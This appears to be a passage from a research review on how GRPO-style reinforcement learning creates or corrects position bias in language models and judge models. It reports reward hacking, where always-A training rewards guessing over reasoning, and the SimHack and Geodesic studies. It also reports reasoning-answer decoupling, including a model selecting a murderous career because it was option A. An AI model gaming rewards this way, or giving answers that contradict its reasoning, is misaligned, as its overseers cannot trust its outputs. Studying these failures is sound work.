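Some questions are so hard that reasoning about the content does no better than guessing. If the correct answers are balanced across positions, both rules then earn about 1/k, D is close to zero, and the exact equation predicts no change. The preference still shifts in a real run because each update uses a limited sample.

On four-option questions where the content rule is right a quarter of the time, the position rule scores 0.75 higher on average when the correct answer is A and 0.25 lower when it is B, C or D. These differences cancel over a large balanced set, but a batch of 32 questions might well contain 11 with the answer at A instead of 8. For that update, D is effectively about +0.09. The next batch may push x the other way, so x fluctuates from update to update.

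Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare the effect of sampling only a few answers to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The resulting fluctuations around the exact path grow with the learning rate and shrink roughly with the square root of the number of answers per prompt.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that under GRPO with no penalty for drifting from a reference model, a policy with several equally good answers eventually settles on one of them if the learning rate is small enough. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulates three equally correct answers and finds that the policy collapses this way even when it starts with equal probability on each, and faster when it starts uneven.

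Those results concern answers that are always right, so in an always-A dataset they apply better to easy questions than to hard ones. A policy that solves nearly every question gets full reward whether it reasons or just picks A. As long as it also makes some mistakes, both strategies have positive advantages, and the one it uses more gets reinforced more often. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under exact updates, when two strategies are equally good, the one that starts out more likely keeps gaining relative to the other. In a LessWrong post, the research group Geodesic simulated this situation with two equally rewarded actions and one worse action. Runs that began with the same even mixture of actions ended with very different mixtures, which varied less with larger groups and a lower learning rate. Similarly, two runs from one checkpoint could end with different position biases even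 though nothing in the data favors either outcome.

Drift may also tend to strengthen a preference the model already has. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on random rewards makes models from many families more concentrated on the outputs they already prefer, and traces this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update may change a probability. One proposed mechanism is that the limit is proportional to the current probability. If a probability can rise by at most 20% of its value, an output at 60% can gain 12 percentage points and an output at 1% only 0.2. A slight lean towards option A might then grow even when the reward carries no information. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings on random rewards as conflicting and questions whether clipping supplies a useful learning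 signal. Neither paper tests the effect of option order.

### Reward from guessing

On balanced questions, a positional habit earns its reward by luck. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, study lucky rewards of this kind in general. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check against an answer key.) They write the chance of choosing the correct option after flawed reasoning as

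(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model prefers the correct option despite flawed reasoning. Implausible wrong options make s large because the model can easily eliminate them. Adding options shrinks only the guessing term, from 25% of λ with four options to 10% with ten.

Guo and colleagues checked sampled responses for spurious rewards, meaning rewards for correct choices that followed flawed reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the responses first, and people verified its judgments. The rate of spurious rewards fell from 24.1% to 9.5% when questions went from two options to ten. In a separate comparison, replacing weak wrong options with more tempting ones cut the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%.

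The quality of the wrong options also affected what models learned. Guo and colleagues trained models on two-option questions in which the wrong option was either the one the model chose most often or the one it chose least often, then tested them on ten-option questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2% after training with the often-chosen wrong options and 49.4% with the rarely chosen ones. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% and 39.9%, respectively. With the rarely chosen options, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every sample and wrote shorter responses. The number of options had less consistent effects, and models performed worse when training and test questions had different numbers of options.

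They didn't measure position bias, but their two changes have different effects in the two-strategy model. Adding options lowers the expected reward of a positional guess on balanced data. More tempting wrong options leave that reward at 1/k but, for a given level of skill, lower the content rule's expected reward. If they cut content accuracy from 80% to 60%, D on balanced four-option data goes from −0.55 to −0.35, so the pressure against a position bias weakens. On always-A data, the same drop in accuracy doubles D from 0.2 to 0.4. More tempting wrong options may therefore improve reasoning without reducing position bias, unless they teach the model enough to make up for the extra difficulty.

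### What the two-strategy model omits

The equation uses plain policy gradient, whereas GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad and colleagues derived the corresponding law for GRPO with right and wrong answers. Their law has the same squared factors, divided by that standard deviation, but no factor of 2 because they use one score instead of two. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when correct programs earned reward more often than incorrect ones and fell when they earned it less often, which supports the idea that the sign of the reward difference sets the direction of learning.

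Applying the same division to the always-A example reduces the onset times from 45 and 21 to about 15 and 6, if the content rule has the same 80% chance on every question. The larger starting bias still produces the earlier onset. Normalization also affects very hard questions, where D averages zero. With four balanced options and x = 0.5, the position rule's normalized lead is about 1.55 when the answer is A and −0.76 otherwise. The weighted average is −0.18, so in large groups GRPO would push slightly against the position bias instead of leaving it to chance. With two balanced options, the leads are equal and opposite, so they still cancel.

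The time scale also depends on other parts of the algorithm. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show that AdamW, the usual optimizer, largely cancels any uniform scaling of the reward when there is no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Doubling every reward would double D in the equation and halve the predicted onset time, but it would hardly change a run under these conditions. They also show that if an algorithm weights answers by the inverse of their length, short successful answers have an outsized influence on the opening words that all the answers share. A reply that goes straight to "A" is usually shorter than a worked solution, so this weighting might strengthen the positional preference, although they did not test that.

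Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping has no first-order effect on the average path when updates are small. Fontana and colleagues find that during repeated updates on the same answers, the optimizer's momentum can carry the policy past the clipping limit. The equation is probably least reliable when updates are large or repeated.

Content skill also improves during training, which would change D. If half the correct answers are at A and content accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, D falls from +0.1 to −0.3, so the bias would grow at first and then shrink. On always-A data, D falls towards zero as the skill improves, so the bias grows more slowly. But the skill can improve only through content-based answers, which become rarer as x rises. The outcome depends on how fast the skill improves relative to how fast x rises, and the equation does not model how fast a model learns mathematics.

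A real network also has no single x. Its preference can differ between questions, and because all questions share the same weights, an update on one affects the others. Every always-A question can reinforce the same choice, A, while the reasoning differs from question to question, so the preference for A may spread more easily than the reasoning does. Real models don't choose cleanly between two strategies either. In the reasoning-answer decoupling that Mishra and colleagues measured, both appear in a single answer.

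With three or more strategies, the starting probabilities affect learning in ways that the equation can't capture. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions that start at probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%. The policy is close to the best one after 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, it first moves towards an inferior action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. When a policy concentrates on an inferior action, failures of even worse actions reinforce that inferior action, and the best action can initially become less likely.

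Geodesic simulated a toy problem that closely resembles the always-A problem. An honest strategy succeeds 80% of the time, a hack always succeeds, and the policy mostly fails at the start. If the hack's starting probability is low enough, the policy learns the honest strategy first and adopts the hack only after many more updates. In the simulations with small samples, however, some runs found the hack early even though its starting probability seemed low enough to delay it. A position bias could in principle emerge in the same way, long after accuracy has levelled off. Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove that language models behave like this.

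The closest check on the predicted timing comes from research on reward hacking in general, where a model earns reward without doing the intended task. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with 33 different training recipes. When hacking began depended on the model's initial tendency to hack, the recipe and chance. Hacking also began earlier when more answers were sampled per prompt, which the two-strategy equation cannot account for because it assumes unlimited samples. A starting preference for A may therefore help predict when a bias will appear, but it is unlikely to be enough to predict the timing precisely.

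### The covariance condition

The two-strategy model requires a named strategy, but the condition given in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) requires only a behavior that an observer can detect in each answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. Sycophancy is agreement with a user's mistaken belief.

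Let g be 1 when an answer shows the behavior and 0 when it doesn't, let r be the answer's reward, and let β be the strength of optimization. Shapira and colleagues assume that training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and closeness to the original model. On a given prompt, the frequency of the behavior then changes by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr), and both the covariance and the average are over answers from the original model. The behavior becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. For weak optimization the change is approximately

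β p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behavior − average reward without it)

where p is the behavior's original frequency. If the model almost always or almost never behaves this way, p(1 − p) is near zero and little changes. Under strong optimization, a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction. That can't happen with a reward of only 0 or 1, because the exponential then has just two values and preserves the sign of the average difference.

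To measure how often reward favors sycophancy, researchers used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where reward favored agreement and fell on the others.

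The formula holds for any such behavior, including choosing the first option. On an always-A question, the reward difference is 1, so choosing A becomes more frequent. The invented balanced judge from the earlier table picked the first response 82% of the time when it was better and 42% of the time when it was worse. If these are its probabilities on every pair, the products p(1 − p) are 0.148 and 0.244, and the reward differences are +1 and −1. Multiplying each product by its reward difference and averaging gives −0.048, so weak optimization reduces the preference for the first response. The negative term is larger because the judge is less certain when the first response is worse. If the judge were 70% accurate in both orders, the two effects would cancel.

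The measurements of sycophancy apply to position only by analogy. They show that a reward difference can predict the direction of a behavioral change, but not how often rewards favor a position or how quickly a model responds. The explanation based on human preferences doesn't transfer directly either. Shapira and colleagues suggest that when rewards come from an objective check, a bias in the reward is best seen as a specification error. In an always-A dataset, the covariance between reward and position can be positive even when the answer key is right on every question, because the fault is in how the questions are arranged.

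The formula also treats the answers to each prompt as changing independently of other prompts. For a dataset where the correct answer is always A, it predicts more correct answers on the training questions but makes no prediction for the same questions with their options shuffled. Whether the model learns a general habit of choosing A depends on how updates to its shared weights affect its answers to new prompts, and only a test with shuffled options can measure that.

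## Training on questions whose answer is always option A

In August 2026, Mishra and colleagues published the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can create a position bias. They took grade-school math problems from GSM8K and gave each one four numerical options. They trained models on 1,266 questions and tested them on 135 others, whose correct answers were shuffled across the four letters.

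The biased and unbiased curricula used the same training questions. The correct answer was always option A in the biased curriculum, while its position was shuffled in the unbiased one. Any consistent difference between the resulting models must therefore come from the position of the correct answer. Because runs also differ by chance, Mishra and colleagues repeated them with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training.

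The experiment used GRPO with LoRA adapters, which freeze the model's original weights and add a small number of trainable ones. For example, a typical adapter might add 65,000 weights to a layer that has about 4.2 million. Training went through three format stages, and the reward depended only on the reply's format and the chosen option. On the biased curriculum, where the answer was always A, a model that wrote nonsense in the required format and then picked A received the same reward as one that solved the problem.

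Mishra and colleagues point out that checking the labels, the reward or the training accuracy would reveal nothing wrong with the biased curriculum. Counting the letters in the answer key would immediately show the bias, but a pattern nobody thought to count could go unnoticed.

### How far the option-A rate rose

During training, Mishra and colleagues tracked how often each model chose option A on shuffled validation questions, and marked the 75% level. A model at that level can score at most 50% if the correct answers are evenly spread across the options. The rate rose at different times depending on the model and seed.

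Averaging over seeds can hide a sudden change. Suppose three runs jump from 25% to 95% at steps 50, 100 and 150. Their average rises to 48%, then 72%, then 95%, which looks gradual even though each run changed in a single jump. The average also doesn't cross 75% until the slowest run jumps. A sudden change can also coincide with the start of a new format stage, so the right comparison at each step is the unbiased run, which goes through the same stages.

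The table gives results on the shuffled test, with the highest accuracy that each option-A rate allows.

| Model | Always-A training | Accuracy | Option-A rate | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 82% | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 31% | 94% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Yes | about 26% | 99% | 26% |

Both biased models scored about as high as a model can while choosing A that often. This means Llama correctly answered nearly all of the questions whose answer was A, but only about 8% of the rest (6 points out of the remaining 75). It would have scored almost perfectly on its training questions, where the answer is always A.

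Other small models also ended with option-A rates above 90%. The larger Qwen2.5 models were largely robust, even though they saw the same data.

### Do more capable models resist?

The Qwen2.5 results suggest that models that can already solve the problems are less likely to learn to choose A out of habit. A plausible reason is that they already earn nearly full reward, so the habit would add little. Questions that a model gets right in every sample also have zero advantage under GRPO, so they don't push it towards A or any other answer.

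The Llama 3.1 8B result is evidence against this explanation. The model could answer 82% of the shuffled questions correctly but still ended up choosing A on 94% of them, so being able to solve most of the problems is not enough to prevent position bias.

The explanation might survive in a narrower form, in which what matters is how much reward a model loses by solving the problems instead of picking A. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this kind of comparison. In one of their experiments, a model earns a fixed reward b for replying "I don't know" to a math problem and a reward r for a correct answer. If its attempts succeed with probability p, an attempt earns p × r on average. Their baseline prediction is that the model keeps attempting problems when

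p × r / b > 1

The experiments tested this in seven conditions covering math, logic and code, with p measured before reinforcement learning. No run that started with p above 1 ended with the model giving the safe answer nearly every time.

In an always-A dataset, the safe answer is A, and it earns the same reward as solving the problem. The ratio is then p, which can't exceed 1. A model that starts with a ratio slightly below 1 can still escape the safe answer, because its attempts get better during training. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving attempts and the spread of the safe answer. To test it, they compared a reward that checked each attempt with a "lottery" that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. On a logic task with a starting ratio of 0.95, all four checked runs declined and then recovered, while all four lottery runs collapsed.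 On a harder version of the task with a starting ratio of 0.92, none of the three checked runs recovered within 160 steps.

If 82% is a fair estimate of Llama's success rate, its ratio was about 0.82, low enough that developing a position bias would be unsurprising. The larger Qwen2.5 models may have been closer to 1. But Bottman and Oblomkov's thresholds come from other tasks and from a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so 0.82 can't be compared with them precisely. A better test would be to train the same model separately on easier and harder always-A questions and see whether it develops less position bias on the easier set.

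Even if this account is right, the robust models might still become biased toward A in a longer training run or one with harder questions, because the biased curriculum never penalizes an answer of A.

A model's family could also matter, apart from its skill. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, 2025) reports that GRPO with randomly assigned rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a math benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, not far below the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Uninformative rewards had this effect only in certain models, apparently because training amplified habits they had learned in pretraining. Llama and Qwen models may also start training on the always-A questions with different habits. The experiment included too few models from each family to separate the effect of family from that of skill.

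### Right reasoning, wrong letter

A biased Qwen2.5-3B checkpoint gave a clear example of reasoning-answer decoupling. The question was about three juice boxes. Box A costs 4 dollars, box B costs 5 dollars more than A, and box C costs 7 dollars more than A. How much more is C than B? The options were A = 3, B = 4, C = 1 and D = 2. The model worked out that B costs 9 dollars and C costs 11, subtracted to get 2, and then selected option A, which is 3. (The boxes share their letters with the options, which makes the example slightly less clean than it could be.)

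The measured rate of decoupling depends heavily on the method. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 19% of items using the program that checks the last number and 66% using the language model, GPT-4.1-mini.

Decoupling rates of 66% and 19% suggest very different levels of remaining math ability. If the model always chose A on a test with answers spread evenly across four options, it would be wrong on 75% of items, and the decoupling rate would be 75% multiplied by the share of items with correct reasoning. A rate of 66% would then mean that the reasoning was right on 88% of items, so the model's math was mostly intact. A rate of 19% would mean that the reasoning was right on only about 25%.

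The program is strict, but it is easily misled because it relies on the last number in the response. In the juice-box answer, that number is 2, so the program catches the mismatch. It would have missed the mismatch if the model had added "so the answer is option A, 3". A language model can follow the argument and recognize a correct result mid-text, but it can also accept reasoning that never quite reaches the answer. The language model's high rate for the Gemma model trained on shuffled answers suggests that some of the 66% isn't due to the biased curriculum. People would have to read a sample of the responses to determine how much.

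A model's reasoning can also become decoupled from the letter it selects without always-A training. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one trained with ordinary GRPO and one with a modified advantage. On two multiple-choice math problems, the GRPO version reasoned correctly but selected the wrong letter. According to the paper, this happens because GRPO also reinforces letters reached by guessing. The two problems were chosen because the models disagreed on them, so they show that the failure occurs but not how common it is.

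Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar inside a model. In their logic task, the model has to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and a collapsed model almost always says it does. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish statements that follow from those that don't. After the collapse, the activations had shifted so far that the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55–98% of the cases where the statement didn't follow. They could still tell the two kinds of case apart after accounting for the shift, so reinforcement learning had changed the model's answers without erasing the information needed to answer correctly. The always-A models may be in a similar state, but the experiment on those models examined their written reasoning, not their activations.

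### Questions outside the training set

Mishra and colleagues also tested the models on 50 MMLU questions, which were not used in training. Several biased checkpoints chose A unusually often on these too, so the bias they had learned extended beyond arithmetic. With only 50 questions, the test could easily have missed a mild preference in the other biased checkpoints.

In a second probe, Mishra and colleagues had the model choose a career, with killing people for money as option A and honest work as option B. This question is normally easy for models. They sampled 50 answers from each checkpoint, then swapped the options and sampled 50 more. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the harmful career, with 95% intervals.

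| Checkpoint | Harmful option at A | Harmful option at B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% (1–14%) | 0% (0–7%) |
| After the unbiased curriculum | 4% (1–14%) | 0% (0–7%) |
| After the biased curriculum | 84% (71–92%) | 0% (0–7%) |

The 84% reflects a preference for option A rather than for the harmful career, because the model never chose that career after the swap. In one sampled answer, the model selected the killing option and then wrote that nobody should ever consider it as a career. Here the model chose before it reasoned, whereas with the juice boxes it wrote down a conclusion and then chose against it.

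The effect was much weaker in other models. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 4% to 26%, and most of the larger Qwen and Llama checkpoints stayed near 0%. Evidently, a habit strong enough to determine a model's answers to math questions doesn't always override a strong preference about content. The intervals in the table cover only the randomness of sampling from one prompt, so the rates could be quite different for another question of the same kind.

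The swap also does not separate label bias from position bias, because A was the first option both times. Testing the biased checkpoints with the letters reordered would separate them.

After the biased runs, Mishra and colleagues continued training on shuffled answers, which removed the bias only partly and unevenly.

### Weaker and accidental patterns

A dataset in which every answer is A is an extreme case, and Mishra and colleagues caution that weaker patterns may behave differently. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how, though it studied a different shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, which could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, where searching is useful, and then tested whether the cue also made the model search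 on math problems.

They varied how reliably one cue, an instruction to put the final answer inside tags, appeared with questions that called for a search. The next table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on two sets of math problems.

| Share of cued training questions that called for a search | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
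| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect nearly vanishes between 80% and 70%. Each row is a single run, so the drop may be less sharp than it looks, and there's no reason to expect the same threshold for option positions. A model that searches unnecessarily can often still earn the reward, because it can ignore the results and answer correctly. But it loses the reward if it picks A when the answer is C, so the threshold for a position bias should depend on the model's accuracy, as it does in the two-strategy model.

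Yang and colleagues also found that the shortcut formed only for a task the model was learning well. The model's accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, and the cues attached to them affected its behavior. Its accuracy on the math problems stayed flat, and the cues attached to those had almost no effect. Skill may help this shortcut form but hinder the always-A shortcut, which would explain why the finding seems to contradict the idea that skill protects a model. A cue that triggers a search leads to reward only if the model can use the search to answer the question, whereas choosing A on always-A questions earns reward without any skill.

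The always-A pattern also occurs in real data. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, always stores the correct answer as option 1. Participants who saw the questions in that order picked option 1 on 38.2% of them, compared with 20.9% on other datasets with shuffled options. The paper treats the difference as a sign of positional bias, but people who know some of the answers will also pick option 1 more often when it is always correct. If participants knew 22% of the answers and otherwise picked option 1 at the 20.9% rate, they would pick it about 38% of the time without noticing the pattern.

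According to *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), some open-source evaluation frameworks put the correct answer at option A by default. A developer who used such a framework to compute rewards, without shuffling the options, would accidentally train the model on questions whose answer is always A. If the developer then tested the model with the same setup, it would score 100% by always answering A.

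### Changing the favored place

Mishra and colleagues trained models towards A but did no matching runs in which the answer was always B, C or D, so their experiment can't show that the direction of the bias follows the data. Some of the effect's strength could come from the letter A, or the first position, being especially easy for these models to favor.

A supervised experiment by Yu, Han and Park (2026), *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fills part of this gap. They trained dense retrievers, which convert a query and documents into lists of numbers and rank the documents by how closely their lists match the query's. Many retrievers do worse when the relevant passage comes late in a document, and the experiment tested whether this comes from the network's design or from training data in which the relevant passage tends to come early.

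Researchers divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write queries answerable from only one part. They kept a query only if three separate ranking models all scored the intended part higher than the others by a fixed margin. They then built four training sets of about 41,000 examples each, with the same mix of document lengths. The relevant part was always at the beginning in one set, always in the middle in another, and always at the end in a third. In the fourth, it was evenly divided among the three positions. They trained eight pretrained models of different designs on each set, for 32 runs in all.

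In all eight models, the favored position followed the training data. The results for Qwen3-0.6B give a sense of the size of the effect. They use a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right documents are nearer the top. When the relevant text came very early in a passage, the model scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. When it came late, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702. The researchers summarize such gaps as

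position sensitivity = 1 − (worst score / best score)

where the scores are for different places in the passage. For the model trained on ends, this is 1 − 0.415/0.702, or 0.41. Training on the balanced set brought it down to 0.07. Across models and benchmarks, balanced data reduced sensitivity by 56–87% compared with the most sensitive of the skewed versions. This cost little in average performance. On the benchmark that all eight models took, the balanced version had the best average score for five of them and was within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

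Before this training, models that process text in both directions slightly favoured early passages, and those that process it from left to right favoured late ones. The training data could override either preference, although traces of the original one remained in some models.

Yu and colleagues also tested the retrievers on three standard benchmarks. The retrievers trained on beginnings averaged 0.393 and the balanced ones averaged 0.345, because two of the benchmarks have most of their relevant text near the beginning. A biased model can beat a balanced one on a test that has the same bias, as a model that always picks A would on GPQA Diamond in its stored order.

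These retrievers choose among documents, and the position that matters is inside each document, so the comparison with answer options is loose. Their supervised training also supplies the right document whether or not the model would have chosen it, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to pick an option before a reward can reinforce it. A model that rarely chooses D might therefore take much longer to develop a bias towards D than towards A, even on data that rewards D every time. Repeating the always-A experiment with each of the other letters would test this.

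## Judge models trained with the order of responses balanced

Choosing by position earned full reward on the always-A questions. Developers of pairwise judges can prevent this by balancing their data so that the better response comes first in half of the examples. A judge with some ability to tell good responses from bad ones then earns more reward by reading them than by choosing by position, so training should shrink any position bias it started with. The bias did shrink in three projects that followed a judge through training, but only one used reinforcement learning. Other judges still depended heavily on order after reinforcement learning.

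### A preference for the second response

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained the pretrained model Qwen3-32B-Base to judge creative writing. The judge writes criteria for the request, critiques both responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. They later used its verdicts as the reward for training a writing model.

A short supervised stage came first. The researchers took 1,000 pairs with known preferences, put each pair in both orders and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the resulting 2,000 prompts. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, which left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples.

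These figures give a rough range for Claude's inconsistency. As before, let F be the share of pairs on which a judge always picks the first response and S the share on which it always picks the second. A first-choice rate of 60% means F − S is 20%. Claude was right in both orders on 50% of pairs, so F + S is at most 50%. If Claude judged each prompt once and gave no ties, its verdict reversed on 20% to 50% of pairs when the order was swapped.

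After one pass through the examples that survived the filter, Qwen favored the second response, whereas Claude had favored the first. Qwen can't have learned this from an imbalance in the verdicts, because they were split equally between the two positions. Perhaps the base model already favored the second response, and 1,000 balanced examples were too few to change that. Testing the base model in both orders would show whether it already had this bias.

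Jia and colleagues then trained the judge with GRPO, again on balanced pairs. The judge received +1 for scoring the better response higher, −1 for scoring it lower and 0 for a tie, with partial credit if the better response scored higher by less than two points. It also received a reward for giving scores in the valid range. The first-choice rate gradually moved to about 50%. This happened even without the extra weighting of advantages they also tried, so a reward for correctness on balanced pairs was enough to remove the average preference for one position.

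### What a neutral average leaves open

The first-choice rate depends on the difference between the number of pairs on which a judge always picks the first response and the number on which it always picks the second, but consistency depends on their sum. Suppose a judge always picks the first response on 8 of 100 pairs, always picks the second on 32, and picks the same response in both orders on the other 60. Its first-choice rate is 38%. If training turns 12 of the always-second pairs into always-first pairs, the rate rises to 50%, but consistency stays at 60%. Accuracy doesn't change either, so the reward gives no direct incentive for this shift. The shift could still happen as a side effect, because the judge uses the same weights for every pair, and an update against choosing the second response on one pair may change the verdict on another.

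The judge's accuracy doesn't determine how consistent it was. Jia and colleagues report 57.5% on one of their writing test sets and 54.8% on the other. If the first figure is the accuracy across both orders, the judge could have reversed its choice on anywhere from 0% to 85% of the pairs when the order was swapped.

They also calculated the first-choice rate for each training batch and found that its variance did not shrink as the mean approached 50%. One explanation is that the judge favored the first response on some kinds of request and the second on others, so the rate depended on the mix of requests in the batch. But even a perfect judge's rate varies unless the better response comes first in exactly half of each batch. In random batches of 100 prompts, its rate would have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Measuring the variance therefore can't replace a test that shows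 the judge each pair in both orders.

GRPO also has trouble correcting a judge that consistently prefers one position. If the judge always picks the first response on some pair, all its samples are right in one order and wrong in the other. With a right-or-wrong reward, the advantages are then zero for both prompts. Jia and colleagues discarded every prompt that the judge got right in all its samples or wrong in all of them. The discarded share eventually passed 95%, and training became so slow that they stopped before accuracy on the test set had clearly leveled off.

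By then the judge was giving the same verdict in every sample on nearly all training prompts. Some of these verdicts may have been correct for good reasons and others may have followed position, but we can't tell which from the discard rate. Balanced data can correct a positional preference on prompts where the judge sometimes picks the other response, but may not correct it where the judge never does.

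### Consistency that rose under supervised training

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, measured consistency during training. They trained their judges, called FARE, on a collection of 2.5 million examples, about a third of them pairwise comparisons. They used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct judgments, not reinforcement learning in the sense of GRPO.

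In each round, the current model writes four judgments per example. A program randomly keeps one correct judgment, or discards the example if all four are wrong. The model then learns to reproduce the kept judgments, and the updated model starts the next round on new examples. As in reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own outputs and a check of their correctness. However, this method doesn't directly make wrong judgments less likely, whereas GRPO gives them a negative advantage.

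Consistency rose steadily on five benchmarks in two training runs, one for FARE-8B and an earlier one that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. FARE-8B started from a version of Qwen3-8B that already had some supervised training, and its average consistency rose from 72.6% to 82.3%. The average for the larger FARE-20B rose from 77.8% before training to 82.9% after.

This method could reduce position bias without penalizing wrong verdicts. In an invented example, a judge picks the first response 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse, or 75% of the time overall. When the first response is better, at least one of four judgments is almost certain to be correct. When the second is better, the chance is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Because the program keeps only one correct judgment per prompt, about 53% of the kept verdicts pick the first response, so the judge learns from examples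 that are much less biased than its own verdicts. If the program kept every correct judgment, that share would be 69%.

This calculation assumes balanced pairs, but it is not established that FARE's pairs were balanced. If the better response always came first, every kept verdict would pick the first response and the bias would grow. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gain in consistency to the scale of the data and say that scale complements methods such as label balancing. But each round added both new examples and more updates, so we can't tell from the curves how much of the gain came from more data and how much from longer training.

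Better judgment probably explains part of the gain in consistency, since FARE-8B also improved on all five benchmarks. But it probably doesn't fully explain differences in consistency. FARE-8B was more consistent than the untrained gpt-oss-20B (82.3% against 77.8%), though it was less accurate on two benchmarks. It scored 79.2% against 89.9% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to style, and 63.8% against 71.7% on PPE Correctness, a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers. Less random output could also have raised FARE-8B's consistency.

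### A fast correction in EvoGuard

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report the largest measured improvement, in *EvoGuard*. Their judge compares two "skills", documents of instructions that an AI agent reads before a task. After each task, another model rewrites the skill, and the judge decides which version to keep. For ALFWorld, a simulated household, they measured how often an agent succeeded with each skill on 100 tasks and trained the judge on pairs of skills whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points.

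This training was supervised too. The judge, based on Qwen3-4B, reads Skill A and Skill B and compares its scores for the tokens "A" and "B" as the next word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, computed over only those two tokens. Each pair appeared once, in random order. The researchers used GRPO to train a model that wrote some of the skills, but not to train the judge.

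Before training, Qwen3-4B answered A on 72% of prompts, and its accuracy was 48.2%. Accuracy rose to 89.6% after 100 steps and 95.0% by the end of training. When the researchers swapped the order of the two skills, the untrained model chose the same skill on 55.6% of pairs, and the trained model did so on 98.3%.

The judge's 72% option-A rate suggests a systematic preference, although Wang and colleagues note that its 55.6% consistency is close to the 50% expected from random choice. If the 72% rate holds over both orders, the judge chose A both times for about 44.2% of pairs and B both times for about 0.2%, so nearly all the reversals came from choosing A. The choices had no sampling noise, because the judge always takes the label with the higher score. Skill A always came first, so the preference could have been for the label, the position or both.

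The model also had little ability to tell which skill was better. By the accuracy identity, it picked the better skill in both orders on about 26% of pairs and the worse skill in both orders on about 30%. Training therefore had to teach the model to compare skills as well as remove its position bias.

Consistency between the two response orders was measured only before and after training, but the accuracy at step 100 gives a lower bound for that step. The share of pairs whose verdict changes when the order is swapped can't exceed twice the error rate, or 20.8%, so consistency must have been at least about 79%. The same error rate puts the option-A rate between about 40% and 60%. The run took about 667 steps (24,000 pairs in batches of 36), so more than half the gain in consistency came in the first 15% of training.

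With a 5% error rate, the judge could have reversed its verdict on up to 10% of pairs when the order was swapped, but it did so on only 1.7%. Most of its remaining errors were therefore the same in both orders, and high accuracy alone doesn't explain its consistency. The judge may be less consistent in actual use, where it compares a skill with a rewritten version of that skill. Its accuracy on such pairs was 86.3%, which would allow up to 27% of verdicts to reverse.

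Reinforcement learning might not correct a bias this quickly. Let p be the probability of the correct label and z be its score minus the other label's. The supervised loss increases z at a rate of 1 − p, while exact policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 increases it at p(1 − p). For a judge that gives the correct label a probability of 1%, these rates are 0.99 and 0.0099. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which raises the second rate to about 0.10. But 92% of groups of eight samples would contain no correct answer, making the update zero, whereas the supervised loss uses the correct label even if the judge would almost never choose it.

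### Finished judges that still depend on order

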